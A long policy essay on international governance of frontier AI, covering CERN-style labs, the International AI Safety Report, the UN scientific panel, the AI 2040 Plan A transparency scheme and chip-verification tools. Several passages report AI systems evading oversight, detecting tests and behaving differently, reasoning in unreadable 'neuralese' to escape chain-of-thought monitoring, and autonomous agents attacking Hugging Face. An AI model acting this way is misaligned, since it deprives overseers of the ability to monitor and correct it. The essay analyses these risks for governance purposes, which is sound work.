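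He also argues that the scheme is fairer than it looks. He estimates that world share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92 on the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. An American national project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because it would exclude nearly 96% of humanity. People too poor to buy shares have no direct say in either case, but Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could invest on their behalf.

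The main advantage of Bostrom's plan is that it needs few new institutions. Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 brought the industry closer to it. But spreading ownership does not in itself slow AI development. Shareholders might accept a pause because a disaster would hurt them too, or they might press for faster growth. Bostrom leaves safety rules mainly to governments, so open investment would work alongside an agreement on the pace of development and could not replace one.

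### What Europe has paid for

The European Union has gone furthest in borrowing CERN's name. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the European Commission was reportedly considering CERN-inspired proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years.

Its actual commitments have been much smaller. In December 2024 the EU selected the first seven "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres for researchers and companies. The EU and national governments planned to invest about €1.5 billion in them. In November 2025 the Commission launched RAISE, a network that helps scientists share computing power, data and expertise in AI, with €107 million for a pilot. The pilot's budget is about a thousandth of the €100 billion, and less than a tenth of what CERN spends in a year.

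In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also announced a plan to raise a €20 billion fund, partly from private investors, for larger "gigafactories", which she compared to CERN.

These projects give Europeans shared computers but not a shared laboratory. Physicists at a particle accelerator work together on the same few questions, whereas the users of an AI factory bring their own projects, and some of these users compete with each other.

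Like CERN's founders, Europe is behind and has an incentive to pool its money. If it spent enough to catch up, it would add another developer at the frontier. That could reduce its dependence on American companies, but it would also make a later agreement to slow down harder to reach.

### What a guarded laboratory could publish

CERN can publish its research freely because physicists who read it still cannot produce a Higgs boson without a powerful collider. In frontier AI, the expensive training produces a set of weights, and anyone who copied them could run the model on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. An international laboratory that published its weights would therefore give its models to every project it was meant to restrain.

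It would therefore need security that few scientists are used to. Belfield describes government facilities where staff work in cramped, windowless rooms, undergo checks on their finances and private lives, and need permission to attend conferences abroad. MAGIC's researchers could go to prison for revealing secrets, and would promise not to work on similar projects after they left. Bostrom asks how any laboratory could prevent theft if its staff came from all over the world and perhaps had diplomatic protection.

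Hausenloy and colleagues answer that secrets can be kept, citing the Manhattan Project, but that project's secrets reached the Soviet Union. One of the most important spies, Klaus Fuchs, was a British citizen working for an ally, the sort of partner Belfield's design would let in.

Several things could still stay open:

- **The laboratory's rules.** It could publish its budget, its voting record and the test results that would make it stop training. These reveal little about how to build a model.
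- **Discoveries made with AI.** Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first products to be scientific advances like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. After a safety check, the laboratory could share such results at almost no cost.
- **Some safety research.** They would review each paper first, even before showing it to scientists from member countries. For example, a method that made a small model safer by getting more out of it could also make the largest models much more powerful.
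- **Older work.** The laboratory could release a method once outsiders had discovered it. If it recorded the date of each finding, as American physicists did with their fission papers in 1940, its scientists could claim credit later.

Outsiders still could not check the most important claims. The laboratory could partly make up for this by copying ATLAS and CMS and having two teams independently test each other's safety results. Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories with separate scientific leadership, and accept that more sites would be harder to guard. Two teams with the same employer might also share its wish to find the system safe.

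A laboratory that did only safety research could be much more open. It could study models with published weights and let anyone repeat its experiments. It would need closed models only for dangers that had not yet appeared in open ones. Visiting scientists could study the closed models inside a company under strict rules and publish their conclusions without the weights.

### Money, time and power

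In 2024, Belfield expected that a leading computing cluster might cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. CERN spread its costs by building one accelerator at a time, and it had to use each one to justify the next. Belfield proposes building AI clusters the same way, and would include companies because they are already willing to invest. But unlike CERN's members, who did not expect to profit from the Higgs boson, companies will expect to profit from the models.

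Setting up a laboratory quickly enough is a harder problem. European governments signed a preliminary agreement on CERN in February 1952, the convention took effect in September 1954 and the first accelerator started in 1957. If an AI laboratory took as long, AI developers might automate much of their own research before it trained its first model. Belfield concedes that the partnership he proposes would miss the current generation of chips, because companies would already have ordered them. Governments could save time by renting existing data centres and, as CERN did, starting under a provisional council.

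Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory, once running, could match a company's pace. This would hardly matter for MAGIC, because it is meant to go slowly and its competitors would be illegal. Without a ban on competitors, a slow laboratory would fall behind the frontier and lose any influence over how companies build AGI. Bostrom points out that neither CERN's model nor Intelsat's stops rival projects on its own. The restraint would come from the ban, which governments could in principle adopt without building a laboratory.

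A successful ban would concentrate power, as Forethought feared a single Western project would. Belfield replies that an allied project would have more witnesses than a national one, so it would be harder for a leader to misuse it or plan a surprise attack with it. That helps only if the allies can see what is happening and act on it. Bostrom's cryptographic keys would give them more control than consultation would. CERN's council has never had to restrain a government that could gain military superiority by ignoring its vote.

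### Why the leaders might join

The United States and its companies would have to share a lead they believe is valuable. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A government that thinks this way might accept a partnership it controls, but it would be unlikely to give China an equal vote. China would have little reason to abandon its own laboratories for a project that denied it the best chips.

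Rendall and colleagues give the leaders one reason to reconsider. At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, nobody can be sure it will be the United States, and the winner might lose control of the system. A shared laboratory would work like insurance, because a leader would give up some of its chance of winning to avoid the worst outcomes. Its value to governments depends on how likely they think those outcomes are.

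Bostrom thinks America and China are very unlikely to share a single project. He argues that if the two governments trusted each other enough to close their national projects, they might also accept simpler arrangements, such as letting one company go ahead while everyone owned shares in it. He concedes that China might still prefer a treaty organisation to an American company.

The safety laboratory would require much less from the leading developers. They would have to lend it models and some researchers, but they could keep their weights, customers and competitive position. CERN's founders also began with research that did not threaten anyone's security.

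## The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel: shared assessment without shared development

Since 2023, governments have tried having scientists from many countries examine the same evidence about AI and write down what they agree on, while each country's companies go on building it separately. This is more modest than a shared laboratory, which would require rival countries to build AI together.

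Bostrom and colleagues' first remedy for the unilateralist's curse was to pool evidence before acting, and these assessments do that. American and Chinese officials who read the same account of a danger have less reason to disagree about whether a step is worth the risk. But a government can accept the account and still decide it would rather win the race.

### When agreed science changes policy

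In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described epistemic communities, networks of experts whose shared knowledge shapes what states do. Their members may come from different countries and disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, ways of testing claims and a policy goal. A scientific community doesn't need a shared policy goal, since physicists can check each other's results without agreeing on energy policy. Haas thought governments turn to epistemic communities when they are unsure what their interests are, often after a crisis. These networks gain lasting influence when their members take jobs in ministries and international bodies.

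One of his cases was the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

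The negotiators left the Antarctic hole out of their discussions because nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. Strong evidence followed within months. In March 1988 DuPont, the largest manufacturer, said it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely. The protocol had allowed for new evidence by requiring experts to review it at least every four years.

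Haas gave much of the credit to atmospheric scientists and their allies inside the American government and the United Nations, but other conditions helped. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and substitutes were being developed. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, so a government gained little by staying out.

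Climate scientists have made a much larger effort with less success. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and their delegates approve its summaries line by line. Its work helped produce a climate convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Most governments accept the basic science, but emissions have been hard to cut because fossil fuels powered most of the economy and the alternatives cost more for decades. A country that cuts its emissions also pays the full cost while sharing the benefit with every other country.

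Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, is more optimistic about these precedents. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that climate and biodiversity show how scientific assessments can spur collective action if they balance credibility with political legitimacy. The climate record supports a weaker claim, that assessments with this balance persuaded governments to sign agreements.

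Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, but like fossil fuels, it has many uses and no good substitute. Governments also expect the country that leads in AI to gain power over the others, a difficulty that neither CFCs nor fossil fuels posed to the same degree.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023 asked for a scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

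Governments nominate the report's advisers but not its authors. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Australia, for example, chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and the independent experts had full discretion over its content. The report does not endorse any policy.

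Under the principles for the *International AI Safety Report* (2024), writers are to explain where and why experts disagree and to present the debate objectively. Contributors should try to reach a consensus, but if they can't, the report can note dissenting views.

This process is much faster than the IPCC's, whose full assessments take at least five years. Bengio's team also published two short updates in the autumn of 2025, because AI was changing too quickly for an annual report. But no government has approved the text line by line, so governments can disown it more easily. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. China stayed on the panel, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* also lists India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine as members.

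The January 2025 edition recorded wide disagreement among experts about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report also divided the question into two conditions. Future systems would need the ability to undermine human control, for instance by evading oversight, and they would have to use that ability, either because somebody told them to or because their training had given them the wrong goals. Two experts who disagree about the overall danger may find that they disagree about only one of these conditions, which they can then investigate.

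AI researchers as a whole are not yet an epistemic community by Haas's definition, because they don't agree on what causes the danger or what governments should do about it. Governments can still act without that agreement. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice, in which it asked the makers of the most advanced models to assess four major risks, including loss of control. Bengio had chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the code, which is the kind of route to influence Haas described. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

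### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, by a resolution adopted without a vote. Each year the panel must summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a way that is relevant to policy, but without recommending policies. Like the organisers of Asilomar in 1975, the Assembly made agreement easier by excluding military uses. The panel therefore cannot assess one of the main reasons governments are reluctant to slow down AI development.

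In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 117 countries voted in favour, including China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, so it has little power to control AI, but the US government may fear that its findings could lead to binding rules.

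The panel nonetheless has two American and two Chinese members. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Members serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government.

The panel first met in March. After a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings, it published its main work so far, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel mainly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Policymakers also face an evidence dilemma, because they may lack good evidence if they act now but be too late if they wait for it. According to the report, decisions about AI are made in only a few places. American institutions produced 59 notable models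 in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, and private companies produced 91% of the total.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the panel for reaching so much agreement so quickly. The American government was less enthusiastic. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the government sent a White House adviser to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July, where she emphasised adoption and economic growth.

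Brookings also reports that the consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments apparently want the UN to help them obtain AI more than they want it to restrain the countries that build it. The panel plans short briefs on urgent subjects, and its first comprehensive report is due in time for the next Global Dialogue, in May 2027.

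Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* questions the panel's funding and its disclosure of members' interests. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. They are a weak reason for suspicion, since none of them is racing to build frontier AI. Members' interests matter more. Wang Jian, one of the Chinese members, founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business, and Alibaba develops some of China's leading models. People with such experience may be the best informed members, but readers need to know about their ties. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, publishes its experts' individual declarations of interest in a searchable database.

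### Red lines and research priorities

Smaller groups of scientists can go further, because they don't have to represent anyone. Senior Chinese and Western researchers have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a prominent Chinese computer scientist. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai between 2023 and 2025.

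Scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross. A system should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, deceive its creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.

Six months later, in Venice, they turned to enforcement. In a statement published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they proposed requiring developers to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. An international body would set standards for this and could eventually commit to methods for verifying that countries apply them. Countries could restrict market access for those that don't comply, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs.

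Companies have taken up part of the idea. Two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul to define the risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. But each company sets its own limits, and nobody has shown that the scientists' statement led to the promise.

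No government is known to have adopted the Beijing red lines, and AI companies have since moved closer to crossing two of them. Several companies hope to automate the work of improving AI, though they can argue that people still approve each step. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to the red line on cyberattacks and may have crossed it. In September 2025 Ressa announced an appeal for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and organisations had signed it, but by early December 2026 governments did not appear close to an agreement.

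The Singapore Consensus is less demanding. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first version in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article from Singapore on the OECD's website. They agreed on which safety problems researchers should work on but set no limits on AI itself. The new edition, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep them under control. Its priorities include assessing the risk of losing control and building secure facilities for testing models.

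A company can support such a list without slowing down, and it benefits if a rival solves one of the problems and publishes the answer. In Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo named an updated consensus and better testing tools as priorities for the next year, and the update appeared in July 2026. There is little sign that any company has changed its research budget because of the consensus.

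### What the assessors cannot see

Scientists who assess AI depend on the companies they are assessing, because outsiders can measure an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. By contrast, the British scientists who discovered the ozone hole measured it from the ground in Antarctica with their own instruments. They didn't need permission from DuPont, a major producer of the chemicals that caused the hole, and the company could not have hidden the result.

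The UN panel acknowledged that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. Some laws require disclosure, but the panel concluded that assurance of safety still depends largely on developers' goodwill. It contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which undergo rigorous independent assessment.

Even a released model can be hard to assess. Some models can detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Researchers can look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but they can do this with a closed model only if the company gives them deeper access than ordinary users have.

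The panel's evidence on automated AI research was also old. It cited a benchmark on which AI agents outperformed human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often at eight-hour ones. Because models had since improved, the panel warned readers to treat the result as a lower bound. The company employees who called that July for a way to slow down could watch newer systems at work every day. The attack on Hugging Face also became public that month, too late for the panel to consider.

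The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that the panel set up an industry advisory council to keep it up to date, and that each working group include up to three experts with ties to industry. This would bring in newer information, but companies would still decide what to reveal. The International AI Safety Report has a similar problem. Its secretariat is part of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests some models before their release by agreement with the developers. The public report presumably can't include what the institute learns in confidence unless the developer consents.

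Drug regulators can refuse to license a medicine until they have seen the trial data, so they don't have to rely on goodwill. Governments could give national AI institutes a similar power over models that companies use internally, and the institutes could share their conclusions, but not the technical details, with an international panel. American and Chinese companies would then not have to admit inspectors from each other's countries, but each government would have to trust what the other's inspectors told it.

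## Plan A, 2026: letting rival states see each other's AI research

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, wants an AI deal between the United States and China that does not require them to trust each other's reports, as they would have to if each country inspected its own AI companies. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the two countries regulate frontier AI together and open nearly all their AI research to each other and to the public. Kokotajlo wanted companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

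The plan is a year-by-year story that runs to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a contributor to the project, explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when cheating benefits them. The team offers the plan as a recommendation and does not claim that any of it is likely.

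### From a rushed deal to a lasting one

In the story, a series of alarming AI models in the late 2020s convinces the American president that the race is out of control. If the United States slowed down alone, China could catch up, so the president proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it shares some of the fears and would prefer an enforced tie to losing.

Under a crude first deal, both countries stop AI research for about six months in 2029 if it needs large amounts of computing power. They declare how much they have, and inspectors visit the sites to check. Neither side has to open its computers to the other, so neither gives away its methods at this stage. Baruch and Gromyko had no such first step in 1946, when each wanted the other to give up something it could never get back.

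The two governments then build a permanent system. They take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because a handful of companies design and make nearly all of them. They trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can audit. Training then resumes under a limit on model capability, which both countries raise at the same time. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still train the models and sell access to them. In the mid-2030s the countries pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on safety. They allow nothing much stronger until about 2040.

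Kokotajlo's team doesn't want a fifty-year halt because it doubts any deal would last that long. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also let people train dangerous systems on ever smaller machines, which inspectors would struggle to find.

### Who would see what

The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the supplements, divides data centres into two kinds. Most would only run approved models for customers. A few research sites, still owned by the companies, would do all the training and experiments. American and Chinese auditors would install monitoring devices there to make sure that each company's records were complete. The records would go into three stores:

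- A sealed store holds the model weights, some training data and a little other sensitive material. Nobody can read it directly, including the company's own researchers.
- An internal store holds everything else, such as code, instructions and the AI systems' written reasoning. People working inside the site can read it, and anyone outside can ask for part of it.
- A public store logs everything that enters or leaves the site, including what the researchers do there.

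Besides reading the research, anyone could buy computing time at a research site and get the same access as the company's staff. A Chinese university could test a partly trained American model, or repeat an American experiment that looked suspicious. Merton's organised scepticism, which hardly applies to frontier AI today, would then apply to it much as it does to published science.

The sites would send out only about one megabyte of data per second, to keep the weights in. People would bid for a share of this, and whatever they extracted would also go into the public store. A thief with the whole connection could still take a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters stored at one byte each, in about eight days. *Introducing Plan A* claims that stealing weights over the network would take decades, but at that speed it would take decades only for a model about a thousand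 times larger. The plan therefore relies heavily on somebody noticing the theft in the public log. The weights also have to travel to the data centres that serve customers, over a much faster link that needs its own safeguards.

### How an objection becomes a ban

In the story, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning on the job after its release. Companies and non-profits around the world notice within days. The method could be worth a lot of money, but regulators judge a model's safety by studying it before release, and those studies would mean little if the model could pick up new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators and independent assessors want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United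 States adopts one too.

Plan A's general rule is that countries ban a training practice everywhere once most of them, weighted by bargaining power, think it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay that quotes this episode, objects that this leaves out half of the deal, because countries sign agreements partly to settle disputes without brute force, as members of the World Trade Organization do. Plan A offers no procedure between arguing and its last resort, "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could wreck the other's data centres but would lose its own.

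The critic also doubts that this threat would keep the peace as nuclear weapons have. Radar can show both sides whether missiles are in the air, but the evidence that an AI project is dangerous might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

A member of the Plan A team replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better scheme. He thought countries would do better with shared research than they do now, even if they had to work things out case by case. That is probably true once the system is running, but it doesn't explain why either government would put its data centres within the other's reach before knowing how they would settle a dispute. The critic suspects that no procedure would suit both, since each country would refuse any that let the other outvote it.

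### A faster method that nobody can read

Many current models solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning in words, which researchers call a chain of thought. People can read it for signs that a model is cheating or plotting. An American laboratory might find that a model learns much faster if it reasons in "neuralese", strings of numbers that nobody can read.

Today, the laboratory would keep its faster method secret. Its own safety staff might object, but no outsider could repeat the experiment to see how much harder monitoring would become. Competitors would guess from its next product that it had found something, or hear about the method from a new employee, and start similar programmes. Each company might prefer that they all kept their models' reasoning readable, yet none would want to be the only one without the faster method. A regulator might hear of the method only when it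 was already in several products.

Under Plan A, outsiders could inspect the experiment as it ran. A competitor or a university could rerun it, measure how much harder the model was to monitor, and publish the results. If enough governments were worried, they could ban the method before anyone built a product on it.

Kokotajlo's team expects the larger effect to come earlier, when companies decide what research to fund. A company that cannot keep a discovery to itself has little reason to spend money looking for it, and it can see that its competitors aren't looking either. Confidential government audits would not have this effect, because the company would still hope to profit from neuralese and would have a motive to persuade the auditors that it was harmless.

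One drawback, which the example doesn't show, is that companies would also lose much of the reward for finding methods that make models both cheaper and easier to read. The team wants slower progress in algorithms, but regulators would have to fund useful research that companies no longer found worthwhile. Being first, even for a few weeks, might also be worth more than the team assumes.

The ban would also come too late to hide the method, because everyone, including anyone running a secret project, would already have read about it. Plan A would have AI researchers publish first and argue about the danger afterwards, whereas Szilard's pact was meant to stop physicists from publishing a result before they knew how dangerous it was.

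### What METR could ask

Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's May 2026 frontier risk report, an outside assessment of the risk of losing control of AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes how little the process let her team see.

METR had to decide what to argue about the risk before asking for evidence. It then sent the companies a questionnaire in which every question needed an obvious connection to that risk. For example, it asked whether their models reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said no. This requirement kept METR from asking the companies to describe their training in detail, though the answers might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of.

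Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. The companies could also redact anything before publication, so for months only a few people at METR could see all the material or discuss it. Once the team could talk to other experts, those experts raised many considerations it had missed. Cotra praised the companies' contacts but objected to a process in which outsiders have to know what they are looking for and cannot openly discuss what they find.

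She therefore thought total research transparency would make AI much easier to govern. Scientists could see which practices were dangerous and whether companies followed the rules. Regulators could write looser rules, because competitors with the right expertise would quickly point out any company that violated their spirit. But she called the plan "a very tall order" and expected governments to settle for independent auditing, which METR itself is developing. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September would learn more than they could from a questionnaire, though they may still be unable to discuss it freely.

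Cotra has some stake in this, since METR would benefit from better access. But she also said that her own organisation's kind of work is second best, which makes her account more believable.

### Finding hidden projects

Open research sites don't help if the real work happens elsewhere, so the AI Futures Project would look for hidden projects by tracking chips. Most advanced chips sit in data centres the size of small towns, which use as much electricity as power stations produce. Sales records from Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers would help trace the rest, and auditors in the factories would track new chips. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

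*Introducing Plan A* assumes that China hides the other 1.5% of its chips and uses them for the most dangerous military AI it can build. A project with 1.5% of a country's chips would take about 67 times as long to do the same computation as a project with all of them. The team calculates that the hidden project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the open projects would have to finish their safety work before then.

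That figure depends on how much the hidden project can learn from the open ones. Total transparency would make nearly all methods public, and a hidden project could use them to do more with the same chips. The team's main safeguard is to slow the discovery of new methods, so that models improve mostly by training on more chips, which a hidden project doesn't have. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain. An extra year or two would matter little, but if a hidden project could succeed in five years, the plan's timetable would be too slow.

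### What the leaders would give up

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' racing model, states usually take fewer risks when they know each other's capabilities. Plan A goes much further by also sharing research methods, which lets the followers catch up with the leader. Bostrom had warned against sharing science and code for this reason. The AI Futures Project answers that the leader doesn't need a lead under its deal, because everyone has to stay below the same ceiling. That answer works as long as the deal holds, but if the deal collapsed, the United States would face a better-informed China.

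Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this makes the bargain impossible to strike. China would sign to gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would regard it as containment. The team concedes that the leading companies and much of the American government would probably dislike total transparency.

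China may not want the deal either. The critic who asked whether Plan A was a deal at all put the American lead at about eight months, and pointed out that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. A confident country might see no need for such an invasive agreement. The team member replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want one. So one country or the other always has a reason to sign, but both need one at the same time, which seems most likely when they are close and neither is sure of winning.

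Companies would immediately lose their main advantage over competitors, which is better algorithms. Cotra wrote that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful firms to wipe out enormously valuable property. The team replies that this property drives the race. Companies would keep their data centres and customers, and could still compete on service and price. But an investor who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 presumably paid partly for secrets that the plan would take away.

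Cheating at a declared site would become harder. A company trying to disguise an illegal training run could not predict what thousands of strangers would look for in the logs, whereas it could study the habits of a few overworked auditors. It also could not easily train a model to be secretly loyal to its owners, a danger that also worries Forethought. The team admits that companies might avoid tests that could embarrass them, since they could not hide the results. But under the plan, a competitor could buy computing time and run those tests.

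Ordinary users might lose more privacy than companies. The critic notes that most AI use would pass through data centres that governments can monitor, and that the plan guarantees full privacy for only a tiny share of use. The team member thinks surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a shutdown, and says the plan would still work if much more use were private.

### Less than total transparency

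The transparency supplement compares four arrangements and gives what the team calls very rough guesses of how many new methods would leak from each.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | New training allowed? | Share of methods that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everyone | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and both countries' auditors; outsiders get edited reports | Yes | About 47% |
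| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send anything out | Yes | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, since large-scale research stops | No | No new methods to leak |

The gap between the first two is smaller than one might expect, because researchers remember what they have learned, and almost half the methods would leak even if nobody published them. By these estimates, publishing everything would leak another fifth, but it would let the whole field check the research. The team considers bad regulation a greater danger than hidden projects, so it thinks this is worth the extra leakage. Someone more worried about hidden projects would choose filtered transparency. The team has no security experts and has asked some to make better estimates.

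Algorithmic security would keep most methods from leaking, but it would be miserable for the people working under it. The two governments would also have to trust auditors who could tell them almost nothing.

MIRI prefers something close to the shutdown. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while letting people keep using current AI. This agreement would not give China American algorithms, and companies would lose fewer secrets. But it would have to last until somebody knew how to build superintelligence safely. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the AI Futures Project's objections, that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse and that a longer pause gives a secret project more time.

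Rivals could share much less and work together only on safety. Even this can help a rival, since safety methods such as training on human judgements can also make models more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of research for the risks that joint work might speed up AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information or give the rival an opening to do harm.

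Bucknall and colleagues concluded that research on verification and on shared protocols might be suitable for rival states to work on together. Improving ways to check where chips are does little to make a model more capable. Evaluations are riskier when they test whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because the people writing the questions need to know things that their governments keep secret. Working together on verification also helps because neither country is likely to trust a tool that only the other has designed and inspected.

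Such cooperation would not reveal whether either country was racing, but it could begin without a treaty and would produce some of the tools a treaty needs.

### Which tools exist

Inspectors can already visit a data centre, count its chips, measure its electricity use and compare their findings with sales records. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a briefing by the UN's scientific advisers, lists what countries could verify "today or in the near future", including where a site is, how much computing power it has, and whether it uses that power to train models or to run them. These checks would be enough for Plan A's first deal. They work because few companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, and because anyone can measure computing power in agreed units.

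The permanent system needs tools that can show what a chip is doing without revealing everything on it. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that these tools would take one or two years to get ready. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a company that builds such tools, says they would have to prove, for example, that a company is running a model that passed certain tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Amodo is still waiting for companies and governments to say which of these proofs they need most.

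Replay is one method still in development. Devices record the traffic in and out of a group of chips, and inspectors rerun a random sample of the requests on the approved model. If the answers differ, the chips were doing something other than running that model. Inspectors can catch a large deception by checking very few answers. If they replay a random 0.1% of answers, someone who fakes 1,000 of them has about a 63% chance of getting caught, and someone who fakes 5,000 has more than a 99% chance. But the inspectors' equipment might leak the company's secrets or its customers' conversations.

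Engineers could avoid that problem by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips used only to answer questions send little more than text. Over a connection limited to ten megabytes per second, sending one full update to a model with a trillion parameters would take more than a day. But researchers are developing ways to train with far less communication.

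Other tools are further off. Regularly wiping the chips' memory would stop a company from building up a forbidden model in small steps, but in an early test by Amodo, wiping one rack apparently took about a day and missed more than 100 terabytes. Cryptographers can prove that a computer ran a certain program without revealing the program's secrets. For AI models, such proofs have taken around a million times as much computation as running the model, though inspectors might need them for only a tiny sample of answers.

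Governments could fund this research now, whether or not they ever want Plan A. Fist and colleagues recommend this in their report for the Institute for Progress (IFP). They also recommend building one fully verifiable data centre and having American intelligence agencies monitor foreign computing without the other side's help. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, adds that strict control of even one stage in making and using AI can be useful, so countries need not wait until they can check everything.

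All these tools depend on frontier AI needing many chips. If a better algorithm let people train a dangerous system on a university's computers, inspectors could no longer find every machine capable of training one. Such an algorithm might first appear in research published under total transparency.
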